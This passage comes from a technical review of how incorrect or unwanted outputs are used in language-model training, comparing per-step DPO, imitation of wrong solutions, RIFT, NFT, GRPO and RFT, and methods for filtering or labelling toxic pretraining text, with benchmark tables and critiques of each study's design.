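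A fuller version also makes rejected answers from correct solutions, which a filter would have kept. It finds the first step with a low estimate and uses the solution up to that step as a rejected answer. The Betty solution, for instance, could become a negative example that ends with the doubling. Adding these examples lowered the error on MATH further for every amount of data tested.

### Credit for steps without a negative gradient

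The advantage of a step is the chance of success after it minus the chance before it. Setlur and colleagues prove a result about DPO on pairs of single steps. Suppose the fine-tuned model π₀ proposes two next steps after the same opening, and the chance of preferring one depends on the difference in their advantages, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The best policy for the DPO loss is then

π(step | opening) ∝ π₀(step | opening) × exp( A(step)/β )

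where A is the advantage. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of success after some opening and is equally likely to take a step that raises this to 80% or one that lowers it to 20%. The advantages are +0.3 and −0.3. With β = 0.1, the odds between the steps change by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, and the bad step's probability falls from 50% to 0.25%.

The same policy is the optimum of advantage-weighted imitation, which copies every sampled step with weight exp(A/β). All those weights are positive, so in principle a developer could get the whole benefit without lowering the likelihood of any step, as long as the failures were used to estimate the advantages. In practice the two methods can differ, since Park and colleagues' robotics experiments showed how weighted imitation can copy bad actions. Setlur and colleagues' version of per-step DPO also departs from the theorem. It compares a shortened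 solution with a complete one written separately, so the correct opening steps of the rejected solution can still lose some probability.

Per-step training depends on its estimates of how good each step is. If the model makes a pointless step but still gets most training problems right, the step looks good, and training makes it more common. Setlur and colleagues examined a related failure on star-shaped graphs, where a model has to write out the path from the center to a given end. Only the first node after the center is hard to choose, because the rest can be copied from the description of the graph. Per-step training from an early checkpoint solved the task, while ordinary fine-tuning barely reduced the test error. But per-step training did nothing for a checkpoint that had already memorized the training graphs, because its completions nearly always succeeded on those graphs and so no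 step looked bad.

### Imitating solutions that fail

In *Learning from Mistakes* (January 2026), Tian, Ma and colleagues trained models to reproduce incorrect solutions, which DPO is designed to avoid. They used Qwen3-8B to write long solutions to mathematics problems, then fine-tuned five models, some smaller and some larger than Qwen3-8B, on either about 3,600 solutions marked correct or the same number marked incorrect. The table gives average scores on four mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, which the training data didn't cover.

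| Model | Mathematics, trained on correct | Mathematics, trained on incorrect | General, trained on correct | General, trained on incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

Neither set was clearly better on mathematics, but on the unfamiliar tests, models trained on incorrect solutions scored about 12 points higher on average. Tian and colleagues trained for 20 passes over the data, so overfitting to the correct solutions might explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because the gap was already large after five passes. At that point, the 7B model scored 30.3 on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, after training on correct solutions and 44.0 after training on incorrect ones.

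Many of the "incorrect" solutions may have been right. Tian and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors, and it attributed 2,599 of 3,660 mathematics solutions (71%) to grading faults, meaning a wrong reference answer or a failure to read the model's answer. If those labels are accurate, the experiment mostly compares problems with reliable answer keys to problems with unreliable ones. A second experiment used questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where the share of grading faults was 23%. In that experiment, the incorrect solutions beat the correct ones by only 2.0 points on mathematics and 1.4 on planning and medicine, and they did worse on tests like MMLU itself for every Qwen model.

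A later paper, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), found no such advantage. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, of which 22,222 were correct and 25,778 incorrect. Models trained only on the incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of models trained on the correct ones, and made 94.7% of the improvement over their starting points. On science, general reasoning and coding, with the usual loss, they scored between 0.9 points lower and 1.6 points higher than models trained on correct solutions. So it is fairly well established that imitating incorrect solutions can work almost as well as imitating correct ones. The evidence that imitating incorrect solutions works much better on unfamiliar tasks comes mainly from Tian and colleagues.

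### Why copying a wrong solution can help

A solution with a wrong answer can be mostly right. If a model writes 40 lines and misreads one number, imitation still trains it on the other lines, including how to set up the problem and check the work. Yu and colleagues found good evidence that models learn these habits more than the errors when they tested models on the same problems used in training. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of these problems before training and 34.6% after training only on solutions with wrong answers. Training on solutions with correct answers instead raised its score from 13.1% to 36.4%.

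Incorrect solutions also come disproportionately from hard problems. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 unfiltered solutions with training on the 421 correct ones among them, and the unfiltered set led to a higher score on AIME 2025, 50.0% against 43.3%. The difference is two problems out of 30, and the unfiltered set was more than twice as large. But the filter had mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems, so the correct set contained few examples of the work that hard problems need. In Yu and colleagues' tests, adding incorrect solutions helped most when correct ones were scarce. A small Qwen model trained on 512 correct solutions averaged 20.4%, and mixing in five times as many incorrect ones raised the average to 26.4%.

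How a solution is written matters too. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that a stronger model's incorrect solutions could be better training data than correct solutions written by people. The paper's explanation is that model-written text is closer to what the model being trained would write. Paraphrasing the human solutions in a model's style made them better training data.

This is compatible with the damage from Setlur and colleagues' planted steps, because their model had already learned to write solutions to those problems, and the planted steps were ones that led it to wrong answers. The models that gain from incorrect solutions are mostly base models that have yet to learn long reasoning, and the benefit they get from the sound parts outweighs the harm from the errors.

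These results weaken the idea that incorrect solutions are useful because training makes them less likely. An incorrect solution contains much that a model should do more often and a little that it should do less often, and a grade for the whole solution doesn't separate the two. Imitation makes both parts more likely and ordinary DPO makes both less likely, so either method can help or hurt, depending on what the model still has to learn. Tian and colleagues' method, GLOW, doesn't use the grades. It trains on all the solutions and gives more weight to those whose loss is falling slowly, which are mostly incorrect early in training. Compared with equal weights on the same data, this raised the 7B model's mathematics average from 52.7 to 55.2 and its general average from 65.6 to 67.3.

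### Plausible mistakes and obvious ones

In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (February 2026), Di, Han and colleagues tested whether convincing mistakes make better negatives. They used GRPO to train a separate 7B model to write solutions that look right but reach a wrong answer. The reward was highest when the answer was incorrect but the solution was properly formatted and a reward model and a judge still rated its reasoning as good. They then further trained three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. In the DPO runs, the preferred solutions were the model's own correct ones, and the rejected solutions were either its own mistakes or the separate model's convincing mistakes.

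The table shows averages over seven benchmarks, recomputed from the individual scores because the paper's printed averages are the sum of seven scores divided by eight.

| Further training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| Imitation of incorrect solutions | 43.3 | 36.4 | 26.8 |
| DPO, own mistakes | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO, plausible mistakes | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

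Plausible mistakes were the only negatives in the table that improved all three models, but only by 0.3 to 0.6 points, and the 7B model's scores fell on three of the seven benchmarks. Using the model's own mistakes as negatives had a larger effect, lowering the 3B model's average by more than four points. Imitating incorrect solutions also made every model worse, as one would expect if imitation mainly teaches habits of reasoning that these models already had.

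According to an automated annotator, the models' own errors were mostly faulty logic, while the plausible ones tended to apply a false fact or theorem in an otherwise coherent argument. The negative examples also need to be incorrect. When Di and colleagues trained the generator without requiring incorrect answers, DPO on its outputs lowered the 7B starting model's mathematics average from 33.3 to 27.0, while the full method raised it to 34.5.

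Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, likewise found that near misses contribute the most. During one critical phase of training, each additional negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional positive one.

### A small penalty on every wrong solution

Reward-informed fine-tuning stays close to RFT but keeps the incorrect solutions. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, give each correct solution a reward of 1 and each incorrect one a reward of −0.2. The loss is

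L = −E₊[ r log π(y|x) ] − E₋[ r π(y|x) ]

where r is the reward, E₊ averages over correct solutions and E₋ over incorrect ones. Because the second term uses the probability itself instead of its logarithm, it can't go below zero, and its gradient shrinks as an incorrect solution becomes less likely, much as in Le Roux and colleagues' taper.

The probability of a complete solution, π(y|x), is tiny. If a solution has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, π(y|x) is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the penalty would have practically no effect. It can only matter if training applies it token by token.

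Each model wrote eight solutions to 3,000 problems from MATH or 4,000 from NuminaMath, another mathematics collection. The scores are average accuracy on seven benchmarks:

| Model | Problems | Start | RFT | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | MATH | 22.5 | 25.6 | 31.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | MATH | 29.0 | 45.8 | 40.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | MATH | 29.5 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 44.3 |
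| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | NuminaMath | 22.5 | 35.9 | 35.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | NuminaMath | 29.0 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | NuminaMath | 29.5 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 42.9 |

RIFT performed best in every comparison, and it used about half as much memory as DPO because it needs no reference model. Its lead over RFT tended to be larger when more problems had both correct and incorrect solutions, as we would expect if the advantage comes from training on the incorrect ones.

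But neither baseline gives a clean comparison. RFT used a learning rate five times as high as RIFT's, which may have hurt its results. RFT lowered the average score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model already trained to reason at length, from 43.0 to 37.9. That is a large drop for a model trained on its own correct answers. With DPO, whenever the model's solution was correct, training favored it over the dataset's reference solution, which was also correct. This was true of about two-thirds of the pairs for the 1.5B model on MATH.

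Liu and colleagues tried rewards of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 for incorrect solutions and got averages of 37.5, 36.8 and 37.2. They consider this a sign of robustness, but it could equally mean that the penalty hardly matters. A run with a reward of 0 at the same learning rate, which would amount to RFT, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared imitation with DPO at matched learning rates in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*. Their data had two correct solutions and one incorrect one for each of about 16,000 problems, all from a 32-billion-parameter model. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 36.8 after imitating the correct solutions and 37.0 after DPO. Qwen3-8B averaged 61.5 and 61.9, respectively.

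Their own method reached 38.3 and 62.7. It gives every solution a target probability, so a wrong one should become less likely only by a set amount. In the example with three correct answers in eight, with grades of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the target for a wrong answer is 61% of its old probability, and for a correct one it is 165%. However, this method also trained on 24 graded samples per problem from the student, so the extra gain may come from more data, or from data closer to the student's own writing.

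### Which wrong solutions are worth training on

The location of the error is the best-supported predictor of a gain. Setlur and colleagues tried two versions of DPO on the model's own mistakes, and only the version that cut each solution at the bad step helped. Using the model's own mistakes is therefore not enough, and Di and colleagues got even worse results with them.

The learner's own mistakes don't seem to be necessary either. In *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), which trains a model to reason about audio, incorrect reasoning written by another model worked better than the learner's own. Quantity may explain part of the difference, because 50,000 questions yielded 31,400 usable examples from the other model and only 4,100 from one round of sampling the learner. But the learner is still useful for locating errors, because whether a step is bad depends on which model has to continue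 from it. A stronger model might never be misled by the needless doubling in the Betty problem.

Closeness to a correct solution probably helps for a related reason: when two solutions differ in fewer ways, more of the update falls on the error. But the kind of closeness matters. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with similar hidden embeddings are the most likely to lower the preferred answer's probability too, whereas Di and colleagues selected for convincing reasoning, which two solutions can share without sharing much wording. The gains from plausible mistakes were far smaller than those from locating the error, although Di and colleagues started from models that reinforcement learning had already improved. None of these studies varied location, closeness and origin independently. Researchers could start by cutting the plausible solutions at their first bad step and testing whether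 plausibility still makes a difference.

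## Experiments in which the model keeps sampling from itself

A fixed set of wrong answers goes out of date as the model improves. Online training avoids this by sampling new answers from the current model every few updates and grading them. Wrong answers should then matter less, because imitating the correct answers in fresh samples moves the model, on average, in the same direction as simple reinforcement learning. Experiments partly confirm this. Training on correct answers alone usually produces most of the improvement in accuracy. Adding wrong answers tends to produce a smaller improvement, mostly on hard problems, and can help the model keep several ways of solving a problem.

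### Positives alone come close to GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on problems from a collection of about 860,000. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems. Their version of RAFT imitates the correct answers and discards the rest. RAFT++ adds two parts of PPO: it weights each token by how much its probability has changed since sampling, and it ignores further changes beyond about 20%. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks:

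| Training | Uses incorrect answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers, scored within a point of GRPO on both models. It also beat REINFORCE, which penalizes every incorrect answer, so using incorrect answers badly can be worse than not using them.

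Xiong and colleagues changed REINFORCE one step at a time on the Llama model to find out what GRPO does better. The largest gain in training reward came from dropping prompts to which all four answers were wrong. Dropping prompts with only correct answers did little, and so did dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it learns nothing from all-wrong prompts. This makes sense, because penalties alone move probability to the model's other likely answers, which are probably wrong too on a hard problem.

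All-wrong prompts can't be the whole problem. Subtracting a prompt's average reward also gives an all-wrong prompt zero weight, since −1 − (−1) = 0, yet REINFORCE did no better with this change in their experiments.

*Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), by contrast, treats the loss of these prompts as a waste of computation. In the GRPO run it describes, with 16 answers per prompt, nearly 45% of groups were entirely wrong early in training and about 35% still were at the end. The two papers are compatible if failed groups contain useful information but penalizing every answer equally is a poor way to extract it. *NGRPO* (2025) likewise warns that a fixed penalty on all incorrect answers can make training collapse.

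RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. The slowdown came after a sharp fall in *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. A model with low entropy writes much the same solution every time, so it has few new successes to learn from.

Xiong and colleagues slowed this fall without negatives by raising the limit on probability increases from 20% to 28%. This kept the Llama model's entropy steadier and improved RAFT++ later in training. The limit mainly restrains unlikely tokens. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before further increases stop counting, while a token at 90% can reach 100%.

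### A "filtered" method that still penalizes mistakes

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that GRPO, as developers apply it to language models, is little more than filtered fine-tuning on fresh samples. Each answer gets one grade, and every token in it gets the same credit, so the whole answer is effectively a single action that training makes more or less likely.

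Their term "filtered" can mislead, because the version that they compare most closely with GRPO also has a negative gradient. It differs from GRPO in giving correct and incorrect answers equal weight, whatever the model's success rate. They also trained on each kind of answer separately. The tests were GSM8K and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target:

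| Training | 0.5B, GSM8K | 0.5B, Countdown | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| Correct answers only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| Incorrect answers only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| Both, equal weights | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

Both models are from the Qwen2.5 family. On GSM8K, all four methods scored within about four points of each other. On Countdown, training on correct answers alone beat GRPO by 6 points with the smaller model but lost by 18 with the larger one. With Llama 3.2 3B, the two methods were about even, at 56.9 and 56.0. These results support the claim that fresh sampling and grading account for much of the improvement, but they don't show that training can do without incorrect answers.

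Training on incorrect answers alone failed completely on Countdown. There are many wrong ways to combine the numbers, so making some of them less likely does little to help the model find a right one. Llama 3.2 1B scored zero on Countdown after every kind of training, including GRPO.

Training on incorrect answers also affected length. The usual form of GRPO discourages long mistakes less than short ones because it divides an answer's total penalty among its tokens. Each token in a 1,000-token mistake gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token mistake. On Countdown, the 1.5B model's incorrect answers eventually became much longer under both methods that trained on correct and incorrect answers, but not when it trained on correct answers alone. This effect may explain some of the growth in length that developers have taken as a sign of better reasoning.

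### Putting wrong answers into a supervised loss

Perhaps the cleanest test of adding negatives to online imitation comes from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, short for negative-aware fine-tuning. Their method starts from the fact that a model's answers to a prompt are a mixture of correct and incorrect ones:

π_old(y|x) = p π⁺(y|x) + (1 − p) π⁻(y|x)

Here π_old is the model that wrote the answers, p is its success rate on the prompt, and π⁺ and π⁻ are its distributions of correct and incorrect answers. Filtered imitation trains a new model π to match π⁺. But if π takes the place of π⁺ in the equation, the equation also determines π⁻, so the incorrect answers can train the same model. With u = π/π_old, the loss on an incorrect answer is

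−log( (1 − p u) / (1 − p) )

This loss is zero at the start, when u = 1, and falls as the incorrect answer becomes less likely. For p = 3/8, it can't fall below −0.47, so training gains little by pushing down an answer that is already very unlikely. The pressure on the incorrect answer also weakens. It starts at 0.6 times the pressure on a correct answer and drops to 0.04 times once the incorrect answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start. In practice, the method applies this loss to each token.

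Chen and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on the incorrect answers alone would lead to π⁺, the same target as filtered imitation. In this limit, the incorrect answers add no information once p is known, but they help in practice because real samples are limited.

The researchers trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 problems, using the same data and general settings for every method. RFT here resamples from the current model in each round. DAPO is a refinement of GRPO. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

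| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| RFT | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| GRPO | 49.5 | not reported |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |

Training on correct answers alone (RFT) achieved 83% of NFT's improvement on the smaller model and 78% on the larger 32B model. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong answers matter more as models grow, but the smaller model had also been specially trained in mathematics, so size may not be the reason. On the 32B model, NFT scored 12.4 points higher than RFT on AIME 2025 but only 2.2 points higher on the easier MATH 500.

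Accuracy fell when the penalty made the loss very sensitive to increases in an incorrect answer's probability, so the standard version caps that sensitivity. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) found a similar limit with older data, in a task built so that the best output lay beyond the positive examples. A moderate weight on negatives earned more reward than training on positives alone could, but larger weights pushed the policy too far and lowered the reward.

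### Training on one sign at a time

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, split reinforcement learning into its two halves. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, sampling eight answers to each and updating on only the correct or only the incorrect ones. They then measured pass@k for values of k up to 256. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@256:

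| Training | MATH | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 / 96.9 | 6.1 / 46.7 | 41.0 / 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 / 91.2 | 11.6 / 43.3 | 62.6 / 92.5 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 / 96.9 | 10.0 / 53.3 | 60.9 / 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 / 95.5 | 10.3 / 50.0 | 61.7 / 97.5 |
| Both, correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 / 96.7 | 10.6 / 56.7 | 62.0 / 97.5 |

Training on only the correct answers or only the incorrect ones raised pass@1 nearly as much as GRPO did. But after training on only the correct answers, the model solved fewer problems with 256 attempts at each than it had before the training. Training on only the incorrect answers avoided this loss. The MATH results are the most reliable, because a difference of 6.6 points on AIME is only two problems.

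On fresh samples, the two halves give the same update on average, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Individual updates differ, however. Suppose a model with one logit per answer gives correct answers A and B a probability of 30% each and wrong answer W 40%. For a step size η, the logits change as follows:

| Sampled answer | Chance | A | B | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
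| A, rewarded | 30% | +0.7η | −0.3η | −0.4η |
| B, rewarded | 30% | −0.3η | +0.7η | −0.4η |
| W, penalized | 40% | +0.3η | +0.3η | −0.6η |

Averaged over all draws, rewards alone and penalties alone both change A, B and W by +0.12η, +0.12η and −0.24η. But each reward for A lowers B, even though B is also correct, while each penalty on W raises A and B equally. With rewards alone, if the first few draws happen to favor A, the model samples A more often, so the imbalance tends to grow. This random drift is a likely reason why training on correct answers reduced variety. Reusing each batch for several updates, as Zhu and colleagues did, can add further differences between the two methods.

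They also trained Qwen3-4B with extended reasoning turned off. With it on, the same model solves 94.5% of MATH problems on the first attempt. Training on incorrect answers raised accuracy without extended reasoning to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%. Training on correct answers didn't improve it, apparently because that reinforced the current style of answering. The model could already answer in the better style, so it didn't need to learn that style from the training on incorrect answers.

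This dependence on what the model already knows limits the result. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on three models. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on only correct or only incorrect answers helped, but less than training on both, and training on incorrect answers matched DAPO at pass@32 but did not beat it. A 7B model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 got worse with either kind of answer alone. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess without reasoning when trained on only correct answers, and eventually wrote garbled characters when trained on only incorrect ones.

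Both groups got good results by giving incorrect answers more weight than correct ones. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues did best when correct answers had half the weight of incorrect ones, compared with the one-tenth that Zhu and colleagues used. Tang and colleagues also counted how many short word sequences in each answer were new. Training on incorrect answers produced the most new sequences and training on correct answers the fewest, with DAPO in between.

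Negatives also have an advantage when a verifier can prove an answer wrong but not right. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains only on the rejected answers. Its method had the best average pass@16 among the reinforcement learning methods on both models tested, and ranked first in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark. GRPO ranked first in the tenth, on the benchmark where the verifier caught the smallest share of wrong answers.

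### GRPO against a carefully tuned RFT

Chaudhry compared GRPO with RFT that draws all its samples before training. In the task, the model must apply several filters and transformations to a range of integers and give a single number, such as the median of what remains. Chaudhry registered the hypotheses and a criterion for success before training Qwen3-4B-Base three times in each condition. Chaudhry searched over 27 combinations of data and settings for RFT but used one existing recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning of RFT is unlikely to explain the result.

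The three sets of training problems were 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 mixed problems that the base model had solved one to seven times in eight attempts. The table shows accuracy on 300 new problems when the model always chose its most likely next token. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
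| 100 mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| 73 selected | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

Only the comparison on the selected problems was part of the registered plan. In that comparison, GRPO sampled 19,200 answers and RFT sampled 14,016, but the gap in their results was similar on the other two sets, where both methods sampled 19,200. GRPO needed accurate grades to improve. Its accuracy fell to 47.7% with random rewards and was 63.7% with rewards for format alone.

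Between 56% and 85% of GRPO's improvement over the base model came from hard problems, which the base model solved at most once in eight attempts. On these, the base model scored 29.0%, the RFT models 23.3–29.7% and the GRPO models 40.7–58.0%. With 64 attempts per problem, however, the base model solved 98.0% of a 100-problem sample, and the GRPO models solved 95.7–96.7%. GRPO made the model more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, but did not increase the number it solved within 64 attempts.

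Chaudhry had predicted that RFT would recover most of GRPO's lead if it trained only on the problems selected to reproduce GRPO's built-in filter. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on them than when trained on the full mixed set. This isn't very surprising, because the selection removed 20 of the 34 hard problems, and RFT's larger sample of 192 answers had included at least one correct solution for at least 15 of those 20.

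After seeing the main results, Chaudhry designed an experiment to test the effect of fresher samples. RFT sampled from the current model three times instead of once and still imitated only correct answers. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points. But this version also trained for more steps and on more answers, and re-evaluating a model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

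We can't attribute the other 7.7 points to negative examples alone, because GRPO also refreshed its samples 300 times instead of three, used a higher learning rate, sampled more answers and weighted problems differently. A version of GRPO that ignored incorrect answers but kept everything else the same would have isolated their effect.

The experiment also covers only one artificial task and one base model, and it trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. GRPO's answers hit the length limit more often than RFT's, and answers that were cut off counted as failures. Even if every cut-off RFT answer had been correct and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by at least 6.0 points. On a separate set of harder problems, the limit cut off too many GRPO answers for a firm conclusion.

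### Problems that resist both signs

A model may find correct answers to a hard problem during training and still not learn to solve it reliably. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, followed problems that small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. After GRPO training, the models still solved many of these less than 10% of the time, even though they had produced correct answers to them during training. Such problems made up 30% of the hard problems for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 22% for Llama 3.2 3B and 17% for Qwen2.5-3B, counting only those that stayed unlearned in all three training runs.

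Giving the model more correct answers didn't solve the problem. The researchers made sure that every group of eight answers contained exactly one correct answer, reusing earlier correct answers when necessary. They also tried groups of 64 and supervised training on correct solutions from another model. Removing the KL penalty and allowing larger probability increases didn't help either. A large gap remained between these problems and the hard ones that the model could learn.

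The correct answers were often poor examples. When asked for the volume of one solid, the model described it as a flat square, calculated an area of 256, multiplied by 1/8 for no valid reason and got 32, the right answer. An automated judge rated the reasoning in correct answers to the unlearnable problems much lower than in correct answers to other hard problems. As Chen, He and Zhao point out, a verifier that checks only the final number rewards such reasoning, much as it rewarded the flawed steps that Setlur and colleagues studied.

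They also compared the directions in which correct answers to different problems would move the model's parameters. The directions for the unlearnable problems had little in common with those for any other problems, so progress elsewhere didn't carry over. Even when the model learned new problems that needed the same strategy, it hardly improved on the unlearnable ones. Since GRPO uses both correct and incorrect answers, adding negatives isn't enough to fix this kind of failure. Llama models given 20 billion more tokens of pre-training had more similar directions across problems, but the researchers didn't test whether those models could learn the problems that the original model couldn't.

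### Why the studies disagree

Differences in sampling may help explain why Chaudhry found a large gap and Xiong and colleagues found a small one. RAFT++ trained on answers from a recent version of the model, while Chaudhry's RFT reused answers from the base model for several epochs. How a method handles slightly old samples within a round also matters. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the weighting and limits in RAFT++ added 3.8 points to plain RAFT without any negatives. That is slightly more than NFT's 3.4-point lead over RFT on the same model, so some of that lead might disappear against a stronger baseline.

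RFT and GRPO also weight hard problems differently. If the model solves one problem once in eight attempts and another seven times in eight, RFT trains on one answer to the first and seven to the second. GRPO gives rarer outcomes more weight, so the correct answers to each problem have the same total weight. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) notes that drawing the same number of samples for every prompt biases the accepted samples toward easy prompts. In Chaudhry's mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 accepted answers were for hard problems, where GRPO gained most.

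RFT could reduce this bias by limiting the number of correct answers per problem, but Chaudhry didn't test that. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that extra weight on hard questions improved NFT. Xiong and colleagues saw little benefit from dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which also changes the balance between problems. How much this weighting matters therefore probably depends on the data.

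The comparison also depends on how many attempts each model gets. On MATH, the model that Zhu and colleagues trained on correct answers only was 2.2 points behind GRPO with one attempt and 4.3 behind with 256. In Chaudhry's experiment, RFT was far behind GRPO with one attempt but within two points of it with 64. One likely reason is that imitating answers sampled once from the base model should roughly preserve the odds between its correct answers, whereas repeated resampling can amplify whichever answers happen to become more common. Resampling may therefore make training on positives more accurate but less varied. Negatives would then be most useful to developers who sample many answers and use a verifier to choose among them.

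## Experiments on removing unwanted behaviour

Training a model only on acceptable outputs usually makes unacceptable ones rarer, and for some behaviors that is enough. This filtering has failed when the filter checked the wrong part of an output, or when the problem wasn't visible in the output. Penalizing bad outputs has removed some behavior that filtering did not, but it has also made some models write worse or refuse fewer harmful requests.

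### Deleting bad text or labelling it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested what to do with bad text during pre-training, before a model has learned to imitate it. They trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. The aim was to prevent offensive language, private data such as names and phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the official style guide. An automated scorer rated every sentence or line, and the methods used its scores differently:

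- Filtering deletes documents with a poor average score and repeats the others to keep the amount of training equal.
- Conditional training keeps all the text but puts a "good" or "bad" label before each sentence or line. In use, the model always gets the "good" label.
- Unlikelihood training imitates the good segments and lowers the probability of each token in the bad ones.
- Two reward-weighted methods imitate everything, with more weight on better segments.

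Conditional training cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering came first or second at preventing the unwanted text on all three tasks, but on private data and code style it reduced capability the most, as measured by how far the model's predictions differed from those of a much larger model. That measure may exaggerate the harm. On a test of writing working programs, only filtering matched ordinary pre-training when each model had 100 attempts. Reward weighting helped little, probably because it still trains the model to imitate bad text. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but had little effect on private data or code style.

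To predict the text after a "bad" label, a model has to learn how bad text differs from good text. Filtering deletes the examples that show this difference. Labels let the model learn from these examples without imitating them by default, as the advantage labels did for the laundry-folding robot in *π∗0.6*. However, the text labels applied to single sentences and the filter to whole documents, so an offensive sentence in an otherwise polite document could pass the filter. Some of the benefit of labelling may therefore come from grading smaller pieces of text.

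The researchers then had another model search for prompts that would bring out the unwanted text. Conditional training and filtering generally resisted these prompts best, although unlikelihood training was the most robust method for toxicity and the least robust for private data. Every model kept getting worse over ten rounds of this search, with no sign of levelling off. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) had similarly found that fine-tuning on selected text made toxic language rarer in unprompted writing, but prompts could still elicit it.

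### Toxic data and later control

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text without any labels. They pre-trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an internet forum known for offensive posts. They then tried to make the models less toxic. One method was *steering*, which shifts the network's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. The scores are toxicity on the ToxiGen test, from 0 to 100:

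| Treatment after pre-training | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Imitation | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, adding 4chan text to the training data made the model more toxic, as expected. After every treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic than the one trained only on clean text.

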